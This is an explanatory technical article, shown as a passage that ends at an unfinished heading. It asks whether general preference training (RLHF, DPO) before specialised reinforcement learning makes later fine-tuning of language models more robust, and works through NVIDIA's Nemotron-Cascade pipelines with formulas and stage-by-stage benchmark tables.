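# Whether general preference training before specialisation makes later fine-tuning more robust

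## What the question is and how an answer would be measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, and often train it again for a particular field, such as mathematics, programming or medicine. Between pretraining and this specialised training, one step uses people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers disagree about whether doing that step early and keeping it general makes the later specialised training work better.

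Suppose a company wants a model that fixes bugs in large programs. It starts with a base model, which has only been pretrained. Given a bug report, a base model may simply continue writing the report. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to respond instead, by training it to imitate the answers in worked examples token by token. General preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers to all kinds of requests to shift the model towards the better kind. The result is an instruct model, a general assistant that can write some code. Specialisation turns this assistant into a coding model. It can involve more SFT, continued pretraining on a large amount of code, or reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks where software tests check the result.

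Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real case that uses all three. The company took Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on mostly code, gave it a short round of SFT on coding tasks, and then ran large-scale RL on realistic software problems. It included preferences about coding style and communication as extra rewards during RL.

Practitioners often leave out the preference stage. In *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from small-budget training runs, Verma (2026) argues that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste and RL teaches judgment, and that taste is dispensable when a program can check the answer. But Verma usually starts from an instruct model, and most instruct models have already had some preference training. Practitioners who skip the stage may therefore be relying on preference training that someone else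 has done.

### How each method produces a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r, so that the scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as:

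Pr(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

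The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the KL divergence. This measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they were at the start of the stage. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately and helps preserve their variety.

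Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, at the best solution to the penalised problem, an answer's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs. The updates favour the preferred answer over the rejected one and are largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

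Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check. In the coding example, a solution earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024).

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the problem may have been trivial. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the RL algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), handles this by sampling a group of answers to the same question and grading each against the group:

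advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer gets that advantage. A positive value makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. In Verma's example, four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one of the four were correct, it would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cursor dropped the division by the standard deviation because it magnifies tiny differences in behaviour when every answer in a group is equally correct.

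An earlier preference stage could help or hinder later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It could help if it gets the model to solve a problem one time in eight instead of never, because RLVR then has something to reinforce. It could hinder if it leads the model to write nearly the same answer every time, because the answers sampled for each problem will then tend to get the same score, leaving RLVR less to learn from. Researchers track this second risk through entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are and roughly indicates how much it explores.

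RLHF and RLVR are on-policy, meaning that they train on answers the model itself has just produced. SFT and ordinary DPO use answers collected beforehand, which *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls off-policy. On-policy distillation is a hybrid in which a teacher model scores the learner's own answers token by token. Off-policy training can pull a model towards text it would hardly ever write, whereas on-policy training mostly adjusts what the model already does, so a finding about specialisation by imitation may not hold for specialisation by RL.

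### Where the question came from

RLHF became the standard recipe for assistants with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for the reward model. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the RL stage recovered much of the loss. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code, although such questions were very rare in its fine-tuning data, an early sign that broad preference training can generalise beyond its own examples. But preference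 training was the last stage, so the study did not test whether it makes later specialisation more robust.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described RLHF as "fully compatible with training for specialized skills", and named Python coding and summarisation. For coding, the Anthropic team first fine-tuned models on Python code from GitHub and then gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with almost no code in it. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, small models got worse after RLHF and large ones got modestly better, but prompting the code model without RLHF did slightly better still. The summarisation result concerns the reward model, whose accuracy held up on both kinds of comparison when the team mixed summary comparisons into its training data. The work is therefore evidence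 that general preference training need not damage a speciality the model already has, at least in large models. It doesn't test whether preference training helps a model learn a speciality later. That question became current in 2025, when Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, claimed that RLHF as a "pre-step" improves reasoning well beyond what preference optimisation alone would suggest.

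### Four meanings of "robust"

The plainest meaning of "more robust" is a higher final score in the specialised field. For example, a coding model that had general preference training would fix more bugs after specialisation than one that did not.

A second meaning is less forgetting. A model forgets when it loses an ability it had before the latest stage of training. The coding model, for example, may no longer write a decent letter. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that average scores measure this badly, since a fact gained can hide a fact lost. They separately count the questions that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtract the changes that guessing would produce. By their formula, a model that falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test should go from right to wrong on about 2% of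 the questions through luck alone.

Measured robustness depends on what is tested and when, as much as on how losses are counted. *CapTrack* (2026), which follows models through legal and medical training, finds losses well beyond knowledge, with the largest in robustness and default behaviour. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model trained on several skills in sequence scored 25.83 on mathematics right after its mathematics stage, 23.33 after a search stage and 6.04 after an e-commerce stage. A test taken after the search stage would have shown only a small loss.

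Another measure is whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning. The general assistant declined to help with a phishing attack, but the coding model made from it may comply, even though its new training data contained nothing harmful. This kind of forgetting needs its own tests because a model can lose its refusals while keeping its general knowledge.

The last meaning is transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the specialised training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measure it by dividing a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. The ratio is easy to read but can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, so the raw gains should always be reported with it. Two of the paper's SFT models had nearly the same average on other reasoning tasks, about 44% and 45%, but scored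 +741.5 and +68.6 on this measure because the first had barely improved at mathematics.

Training can succeed by one of these meanings and fail by another, so testing only the target field can miss losses elsewhere. One of the same SFT models rose from 27.7% to 49.8% on mathematics while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

### The comparison that would answer it

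A clean test needs four versions of one model. Write P for the general preference stage, D for the specialisation, 0 for neither, and S for the score on whichever test fits the meaning of "robust" at issue. With invented scores on a coding test, the four might look like this:

| | Without specialisation | With specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference stage | S(0) = 30 | S(D) = 60 |
| With preference stage | S(P) = 40 | S(PD) = 65 |

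The head start is S(P) − S(0), what the preference stage adds before any specialisation: 10 points here. The interaction is [S(PD) − S(P)] − [S(D) − S(0)], the gain from specialisation with the preference stage minus the gain without it. Here that is 25 − 30, or −5. A little algebra ties the two together:

S(PD) − S(D) = head start + interaction

A positive interaction means that specialisation improved the score more than it would have without the preference stage. A zero interaction means that it added the same amount either way, so the model keeps its head start. A negative interaction means that it added less, though the final model may still be better, as in the table, where it leads by 5 points. If a negative interaction exactly cancels the head start, the preference stage has made no difference to the final score. If it exceeds the head start, the preference stage has lowered it.

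A negative interaction, in which the earlier stage reduces the gain from the later one, often occurs because the earlier stage had already produced part of that gain, rather than because it made the model rigid. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect from pretraining. RL added least when pretraining had already covered much of the task. It added most, over 22 points on the hardest problems, when pretraining had given the model limited but real exposure to difficult material. The measurement scale also affects the size of the gain. Going from 60% to 80% and going from 90% to 95% both halve the errors, but one is a gain of 20 points and the other a gain of 5.

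The interaction should never be reported without the scores used to calculate it. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests both before and after coding training, while an instruct model falls from 95% to 70%. The interaction is −25 percentage points, but the instruct model is still far safer, and the base model had only 5 points to lose.

The comparison has to include scores after specialisation, because scores before it can be a poor guide to them. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, varied the SFT that came before RLVR. In one set-up with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores before RL explained only 43% of the variation in scores after it. With a Qwen3 model, repeating the SFT data raised the score before RL but lowered the final one. They varied SFT rather than preference training, but the same caution about measurement applies.

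Published training records rarely include all four versions. For their 405-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues report scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, of 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. Taking the SFT model as the starting point, the head start is −3.5 and the later gain is 7.4. They give no score for a model that went straight from SFT to RLVR, so the interaction can't be calculated. If that model had also scored 67.3, the interaction would be +3.5 and the preference stage would have made no difference to the final MATH score. If it had scored 70.8, the interaction would be zero and the preference stage would have lowered the final score by 3.5 points.

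## A model trained on human preferences first: the Nemotron-Cascade record

NVIDIA released Nemotron-Cascade, a family of language models, on 8 December 2025. It gave the models general preference training before any reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and published scores measured after every stage. Most of the improvement in competitive programming came during the preference stage. It is less clear why, or whether the finished models would have been worse without that stage.

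### The order of training

Wang and colleagues built three models from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. The 8B-Thinking and 14B-Thinking models always write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The third, a "unified" 8B model, either reasons at length or answers immediately, depending on a tag in the user's message.

Training began with SFT on answers written mostly by larger DeepSeek models. The data included about 4.7 million worked answers in mathematics, 2.8 million in code, and 2.8 million samples of general conversation and tasks. The models had already specialised heavily by imitation before preference training started, so Nemotron-Cascade is evidence about how general preference training affects later specialisation by RL, but not by SFT.

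Five RL stages followed, from the most general to the most specialised. All of them used GRPO, made a single update from each batch of fresh answers and had no KL penalty. These are the settings for the 8B-Thinking model:

| Stage | What earned reward | Length limit (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Score from a reward model | 12K | 800 |
| Instruction-following RL | Meeting checkable constraints, plus the reward model's score | 8K, then 16K | 850 |
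| Mathematics RL | Correct final answer | 24K, 32K, then 40K | 500 |
| Code RL | Passing every test | 44K | 64 |
| Software-engineering RL | Similarity to a human programmer's fix | 16K | 60 |

Preference training did not stop completely after RLHF. In the instruction-following stage, a program checked constraints such as a word limit. In early experiments that check alone made the models worse at pleasing people, because a poor summary of under 300 words still got full marks. For the two thinking models, the team therefore brought the reward model back:

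reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the reward model's score for an answer is above or below the average for answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function maps z to between 0 and 1, so among answers that obey the instructions, those with higher scores earn more reward. The unified model was rewarded on the rule check alone, and only when answering without reasoning.

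### The preference stage step by step

The team first trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human judgments. The team made the rest by rewriting prompts to ask for something slightly different. A stronger model's answer to the rewritten prompt served as the rejected answer, and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt served as the preferred one. These pairs are difficult to judge because the rejected answer comes from the stronger model.

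Nemotron-Cascade trained its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which proved a slightly better starting point than WorldPM, a version already trained on about 15 million preference pairs. The reward model was trained for one pass over its own set of preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit its scores.

During RLHF, the language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, with at most 12K tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The training program gave the reward model only the prompt and the final answer, without the reasoning. If the language model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the reward model received the whole unfinished text and usually scored it low. If an answer to an English prompt slipped into another language, it got ten points less than the lowest score in the batch.

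Wang and colleagues took the prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts led to misleading scores and sometimes made the run collapse. They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where a reward model is less reliable than a program that checks the answer. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025, a test of 30 competition problems, by 2%. They give no table for that experiment, but it suggests that preference training helps a speciality most when its prompts exclude that speciality.

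The usual RLHF recipe includes a KL penalty, but leaving it out made little difference here. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 recent competitive programming problems, the unified model scored 65.7 with the penalty and two other stabilising measures, and 65.9 without them. Both scores were about nine points above the SFT model's.

### Scores after each stage

The table shows the two thinking models' scores during training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues. In ArenaHard, a GPT-4 model judges answers to 500 difficult user requests, as a stand-in for human preference. IFEval measures how often a model follows every checkable instruction in a prompt.

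| | SFT | RLHF | Instruction RL | Maths RL | Code RL | Software RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B-Thinking** | | | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
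| **14B-Thinking** | | | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 43.1 |
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |

The 14B model gained 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 between SFT and the end of training. RLHF, whose prompts contained no competitive programming, accounts for 9.2 of them, or 80%. The four later stages changed the score by +0.4, −0.3, +2.4 and −0.2. The 2.4-point gain came from code RL, the stage aimed at this test, and was about a quarter of the gain from RLHF. In the 8B model, RLHF supplied 10.6 of 14.7 points.

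These shares depend on the order of the stages, however, because the first stage is credited with gains that any of them could have produced. RLHF also ran for many more updates, with 900 on the 14B model against 64 for code RL. The figures show when the improvement arrived, and a different order might have moved much of it to another stage.

In mathematics, by contrast, RLHF raised the 8B model's AIME 2025 score by 3.5 points, but instruction-following RL then lowered it by 2.8. Mathematics RL therefore began at 72.3, only 0.7 points above the score after SFT. That lead is too small to distinguish from noise on such a small test. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA paper, reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for AIME 2024, even when scores are averaged over 64 attempts per problem. The next 500 updates, during mathematics RL, added 7.9 points. In the 14B model,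 RLHF had added only 0.7 points.

The preference stage also hurt instruction following, lowering IFEval scores by 20.8 points in the 8B model and 13.6 in the 14B model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the RLHF prompts and the type of prompt in IFEval, and to a reward model that gives more weight to qualities people like than to strict adherence to constraints. Instruction-following RL then more than recovered the loss, raising the 8B model's score from 45.5 to 83.3. A developer who went straight from RLHF to mathematics would have skipped the stage that repaired this damage.

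### How much of the preference training survived

ArenaHard is the best available measure of whether later training erased what the models learned from RLHF. The 8B-Thinking model's score dropped from 89.9 after RLHF to 85.8 at the end of training, and the 14B model's dropped from 93.1 to 89.5. Each kept a little over three quarters of its RLHF gain. The unified model kept almost 90% of its gain, ending at 87.9 after a peak of 90.1.

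Most of the loss came from instruction-following RL, which lowered the 8B-Thinking model's score by 3.6 points and the 14B's by 2.9. Mathematics, code and software-engineering RL together lowered their scores by only 0.5 and 0.7 points, and the unified model's by 0.1. Those three stages did not use the reward model, so the preference gains lasted through hundreds of updates with nothing directly reinforcing them.

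Wang and colleagues offer four arguments for why sequential RL causes so little forgetting. One is that the model generates its own training data, so it keeps sampling old behaviours as long as they are useful, whereas in SFT the old examples disappear from the data. This protects only the behaviours that the new prompts call for. A model solving equations gets little practice at writing letters, so the argument is a better explanation for why clear reasoning survives mathematics RL than for the ArenaHard scores.

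The Nemotron-Cascade paper also argues that RL optimises for high reward rather than for reproducing particular tokens, so an update can improve the outcome while leaving most of the model's behaviour unchanged. In mathematics RL, for example, many different answers earn full reward, including ones in the style that RLHF taught.

Their third argument is that the rewards mostly agree. Human raters and answer-checking programs both reward accuracy, and less rambling helps in almost every field. If this is right, a model should forget earlier training when rewards conflict, particularly if the prompts are similar. The results fit this well. RLHF and training in strict instruction following had conflicting rewards on similar prompts, and each lowered the other's score.

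The last argument concerns the training design. The team kept the prompts of different stages apart and moved from general to specialised training so that generic habits would not overwrite specialised skills. Every published run followed this design, so its effect can't be separated from that of RL itself.

The paper has no separate experiment for any of the four arguments. The nearest comparison with SFT is in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes NVIDIA's earlier recipe of mathematics RL followed by code RL, with no preference stage. Mathematics RL alone raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 53.1 to 58.9 on LiveCodeBench v5, an earlier and smaller version of the coding test. Another model of the same size, which had only SFT on mathematics, scored 19.3. The two models had different training histories, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

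ArenaHard also covers only part of what people want from a general assistant, and its average score can hide losses, as Harmon and colleagues warned. None of the stage-by-stage tables includes a test of refusals, so the record can't show whether safe behaviour lasted as well as the behaviour people prefer.

### Why the team put RLHF first

In an early study, the team did mathematics and code RL first, then RLHF and instruction following. It later moved RLHF to the start, for which Wang and colleagues give two main reasons. RLHF made the models' reasoning shorter and less repetitive, which gave mathematics RL a better starting point than the SFT models did. It also greatly reduced the number of updates mathematics RL needed.

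Nemotron-Cascade supports the second reason by reporting that five different 8B checkpoints all reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 updates. But it doesn't give the number of updates for a model that started from SFT alone, so the size of the saving is unknown. The similar scores could also mean that the starting point doesn't matter very much.

Mathematics RL also reduced the differences between models. Its 24K stage forced models that reasoned at excessive length to be briefer, and brought all the models to about 16K tokens per answer on the training problems. Wang and colleagues say this is why the later stages worked on many different models with little retuning. A model without RLHF might have caught up during the 24K stage.

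The reports on other orders are brief:

- The early study, with RLHF after mathematics and code, has no table comparing its final scores with those of the chosen order.
- Putting instruction-following RL before RLHF gave "much worse results", also without a table.
- Going straight from RLHF to mathematics RL gave "very similar results", again without a table.

These are useful accounts from people who ran the experiments, but nobody else can judge how large the differences were or check whether the runs had equal amounts of training. The team has since changed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and now holds that no single order is best for every model.

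The record provides little evidence about rigidity, the worry that early preference training leaves a model too uniform to explore. Wang and colleagues attribute a drop in entropy to the instruction-following stage. They report that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, restored entropy during mathematics and code RL. The temperature was 0.6 in RLHF and instruction-following RL, and mostly 1.0 to 1.2 in mathematics and code RL. Without the higher temperature, the later gains might have been smaller.

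### Shorter reasoning as a rival explanation

RLHF rewarded answers that people would prefer and, at the same time, penalised reasoning that ran past 12K tokens. If the length penalty produced most of the coding gain, then training on human preferences contributed little to it.

The team's account makes this plausible. Its small and medium-sized SFT models failed to finish 15–20% of their AIME answers within a 32K-token limit. After RLHF, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench v6 and scored higher on easy, medium and hard problems.

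A rough calculation suggests that unfinished answers could account for the entire gain from RLHF. Suppose RLHF only got the model to finish its answers, and that the unfinished ones would otherwise have been right as often as the finished ones. The score before RLHF would then equal the score after it multiplied by the share of answers the model used to finish. For the 14B model, 63.1 divided by 72.3 is 0.87, so 13% of answers left unfinished before RLHF would explain the whole gain. For the 8B model, the figure is 16%.

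Those shares are close to the 15–20% reported for AIME, but there are reasons to think the true effect was smaller. The published scores come from tests with a 64K limit, which is twice as large, and the problems on which a model runs out of space are probably harder than average. AIME scores rose by only 3.5 and 0.7 points after RLHF, which suggests that few easy gains were available there. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of unfinished LiveCodeBench answers, which would settle the question.

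A model can also learn brevity without human preferences. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and gave no reward to any answer over a fixed length. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell as the answers got shorter. They then normalised rewards over the whole batch, loosened a cap on updates to unlikely tokens and skipped questions on which every attempt earned the same reward. Answers shrank by more than 70% and accuracy recovered fully. A length limit and an answer checker can therefore shorten answers as RLHF did, but in that experiment they only preserved accuracy, which is well short of a ten-point gain.

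Chen and colleagues found that training a model to be brief can take time to help. They began mathematics RL with an 8K-token limit on responses, and their 7B model got worse at first, taking 1,000 to 2,000 updates to recover. When they raised the limit to 16K, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 updates. Starting at 24K, without the short stage, improved the model very little. Learning to be brief had prepared the model for later training, as RLHF supposedly does, but the only reward was for correct answers.

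One result suggests that shorter reasoning does not fully explain the gains from RLHF. For the unified model, Wang and colleagues compared RLHF on reasoned answers only, on direct answers only and on an equal mix. The mix gave the best results in mathematics and coding, even though the tests used reasoned answers. If RLHF helped only by shortening the reasoning, training on reasoned answers alone should have worked best.

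Another experiment shows that the coding gain depends on what the model has already learned. The team applied RLHF to the 7B model from *AceReason-Nemotron*, which had already been trained with RL on mathematics and code. With a 7B reward model, its best checkpoints scored between 50.1 and 50.8 on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with the 51.8 that Chen and colleagues had reported before RLHF. Using reward models of up to 72B changed the coding scores by no more than 1%. The evaluations may have differed slightly, but RLHF produced nothing close to a ten-point gain. One would expect this if RLHF and the specialised stages partly teach the same thing, perhaps brevity or a broader improvement in reasoning.

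### The missing run

A clean test needs four versions of the model, and Wang and colleagues publish three: the SFT model, the model after RLHF and the model after all the stages. The missing version would go from SFT to the specialised stages without RLHF. Without it, readers can't tell how RLHF interacts with the specialised stages or how it affects the final score.

Earlier NVIDIA results suggest what the fourth version, without RLHF, might score. On LiveCodeBench v5, the 14B model rose from 66.1 after SFT to 77.5 at the end. Without RLHF, it would need to gain 11.4 points from the other stages to match that score, and the 8B-Thinking model would need 14.9 to match its own. Chen and colleagues gained 8.0 points at 14B and 14.2 at 7B from mathematics and code RL alone, but their models started much lower, at 53.1 and 37.6, so they had more room to improve. On these figures, the version without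 RLHF would probably finish somewhat behind, but by much less than the nine or ten points that RLHF added when it was applied.

Mathematics RL also improved coding less when it came after RLHF. In the earlier recipe, it raised LiveCodeBench v5 scores by 6.8 points at 7B and 5.8 at 14B. In Nemotron-Cascade, it raised the 8B-Thinking model's score by 2.2 points and lowered the 14B model's by 0.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models already being able to reason well. In terms of the four-version test, this points to a negative interaction.

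A head start can shrink for the same reason, though it doesn't always. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* applied its predecessor's RL recipe to a model with better SFT. On LiveCodeBench v5, the new model's lead over the earlier one shrank from 11.2 points before RL to 5.4 afterwards, but on AIME 2025 it grew from 9.4 to 11.2. As in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the two models differed in SFT, not in preference training.

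All these figures come from overlapping teams at one company, working with Qwen models. The three Nemotron-Cascade models use the same recipe, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the recipe is repeatable than that it would work on another base model.

Outside researchers could fill much of the gap, because NVIDIA has released intermediate checkpoints of the unified 8B model, and Wang and colleagues have published the data for RLHF and mathematics RL. One group of models could go straight from SFT to mathematics RL, and another could have RLHF first, with equal computing time for both. A third group, given the same prompts and 12K limit as in RLHF but rewarded only for finishing, would help to separate the effect of preference training from that of response length.

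## Later training pipelines that moved or dropped the preference stage

In March 2026, three months after Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA released Nemotron-Cascade 2, with general preference training fourth among the stages after SFT. Other developers who described their pipelines in 2026 put preference training last, mixed it with other rewards or left it out. Their reasons are often more informative than their scores, because developers seldom train the same model in two orders.

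### Nemotron-Cascade 2 starts with instruction following

The new model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. After SFT, Yang and colleagues trained it in this order:

1. Instruction-following RL, for about 180 updates
2. Multi-domain RL on multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70
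3. On-policy distillation, for 52
4. RLHF, for about 30
5. Long-context RL, on questions about long documents, for about 30
6. Code RL, for 22
7. Software-engineering RL, first on single code repairs and then on whole tasks in which the model edits and runs programs

They argue that the best order is "not a universal constant". It depends on how the model behaves when RL begins, which had changed since the first Nemotron-Cascade because of better SFT data and harder RL tasks. Their rule of thumb is to choose the order in which later stages undo the least of what earlier stages achieved, while giving priority to the fields that matter most.

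Instruction-following RL can lower scores on tests of human preference such as ArenaHard, whereas the team found that its new RLHF had a "negligible impact" on instruction following. It therefore made sense to run instruction-following RL first and let RLHF restore the preference scores. This order also let the team drop the reward model from instruction-following RL, which reduced the compute needed for that stage. The early stage produced a model that was good at following instructions and could later serve as a teacher.

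In the first Nemotron-Cascade, the damage had run both ways. The RLHF stage itself has changed a great deal since then:

| | Nemotron-Cascade, 8B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 800 | About 30 |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.03 |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 12K | 16K |
| Reward model | Scores each answer separately | Compares answers in pairs and writes out its reasoning before scoring |

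The new reward model makes 120 comparisons for a prompt with 16 answers. Yang and colleagues otherwise leave the KL penalty out of their RL, but they added it here to protect the model's other abilities. The KL coefficient sets the strength of this penalty.

Any of these changes could explain why RLHF no longer hurts instruction following. The simplest explanation is that 30 penalised updates give a model little opportunity to forget. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, after instruction-following RL and 82.9% at the end of training, which fits the team's account. But when the team included answers without reasoning in RLHF, preference scores rose slightly and instruction following fell too far for the model to recover fully. The first Nemotron-Cascade had done best with an equal mix of answers with and without reasoning.

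Wang and colleagues had put RLHF first largely because it prepared the model for mathematics RL. That reason no longer applied to Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has no separate mathematics RL stage and whose SFT model was already very good at competition mathematics. The new pipeline runs RLHF later, but still before code and software-engineering RL.

### Distillation as a repair for forgetting

Yang and colleagues report that a careful order reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it as the number of training tasks grows. Some RLVR stages lowered entropy and shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. Their remedy is multi-domain on-policy distillation, which uses a different teacher for each kind of prompt. Each token written by the student, the model in training, gets its own advantage:

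advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability for it) − log(student's probability for it)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6. The advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher 0.1, the advantage is about −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, the advantage is the KL divergence between student and teacher with a minus sign in front. Raising it towards zero therefore brings the two into agreement on the kind of text the student actually writes. The quantity that training minimises is:

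loss = − average over tokens of [w × advantage × log(student's probability)]

The advantage is a constant in this step. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The weight w, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, corrects for this. The team ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.

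Under GRPO, a good step in a failed solution gets the same blame as the mistake that ruined it. Distillation grades each token separately, which should make learning faster. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ArenaHard v2, whose "hard prompts" are mostly difficult software and mathematics questions:

| Method | Updates | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
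| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation used 512 answers per update, or about 27,000 in all. If the RLHF run had the same settings as the main RLHF stage, it used 2,048 per update and about 328,000 in all, roughly twelve times as many. But this comparison understates the training distillation required, because its preference teacher was a copy of the SFT model that had already been through RLHF, and the 52 updates don't include that teacher's training. Distillation was also no better at creative writing, where human taste matters most. Its lead on hard prompts may come partly from the other two teachers, one for mathematics and one for the multi-domain tasks.

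The preference teacher also complicates the claim that NVIDIA moved RLHF later in the pipeline. The team ran RLHF directly after SFT on a side branch, then distilled the result into the main model. The main model had therefore already learned from RLHF indirectly before its own 30 RLHF updates.

The best mathematics teacher the team found was the SFT checkpoint from before any RL. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 updates, which Yang and colleagues describe as recovering the teacher's level. The earlier RL stages had therefore lowered the model's score by about two points. The loss is small on a 30-problem test, but it is evidence against any strong claim that on-policy training prevents forgetting. The quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of the ability but had become less likely to use it. Ordinary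 GRPO on mathematics problems recovered about half the loss in 25 updates.

Shorter reasoning apparently had opposite effects in the two pipelines. The first Nemotron-Cascade models often ran out of tokens before answering, so learning to be brief could help them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 had up to 131,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and its team links shorter reasoning to worse mathematics. The value of an early stage that shortens answers seems to depend on whether the SFT model writes more than it needs to.

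*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a similar repair at the end of training. It explains that optimising for one objective after another can gradually degrade what the model learned earlier. To restore it, the developers use the final checkpoints of the preceding stages as teachers, with prompts from each teacher's training data. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a teacher of this kind "a memory of a previous training stage". If such a repair takes little compute and works reliably, the order of the stages matters less, because developers can restore what a badly placed stage has damaged.

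### ZAYA1-8B leaves preferences until last

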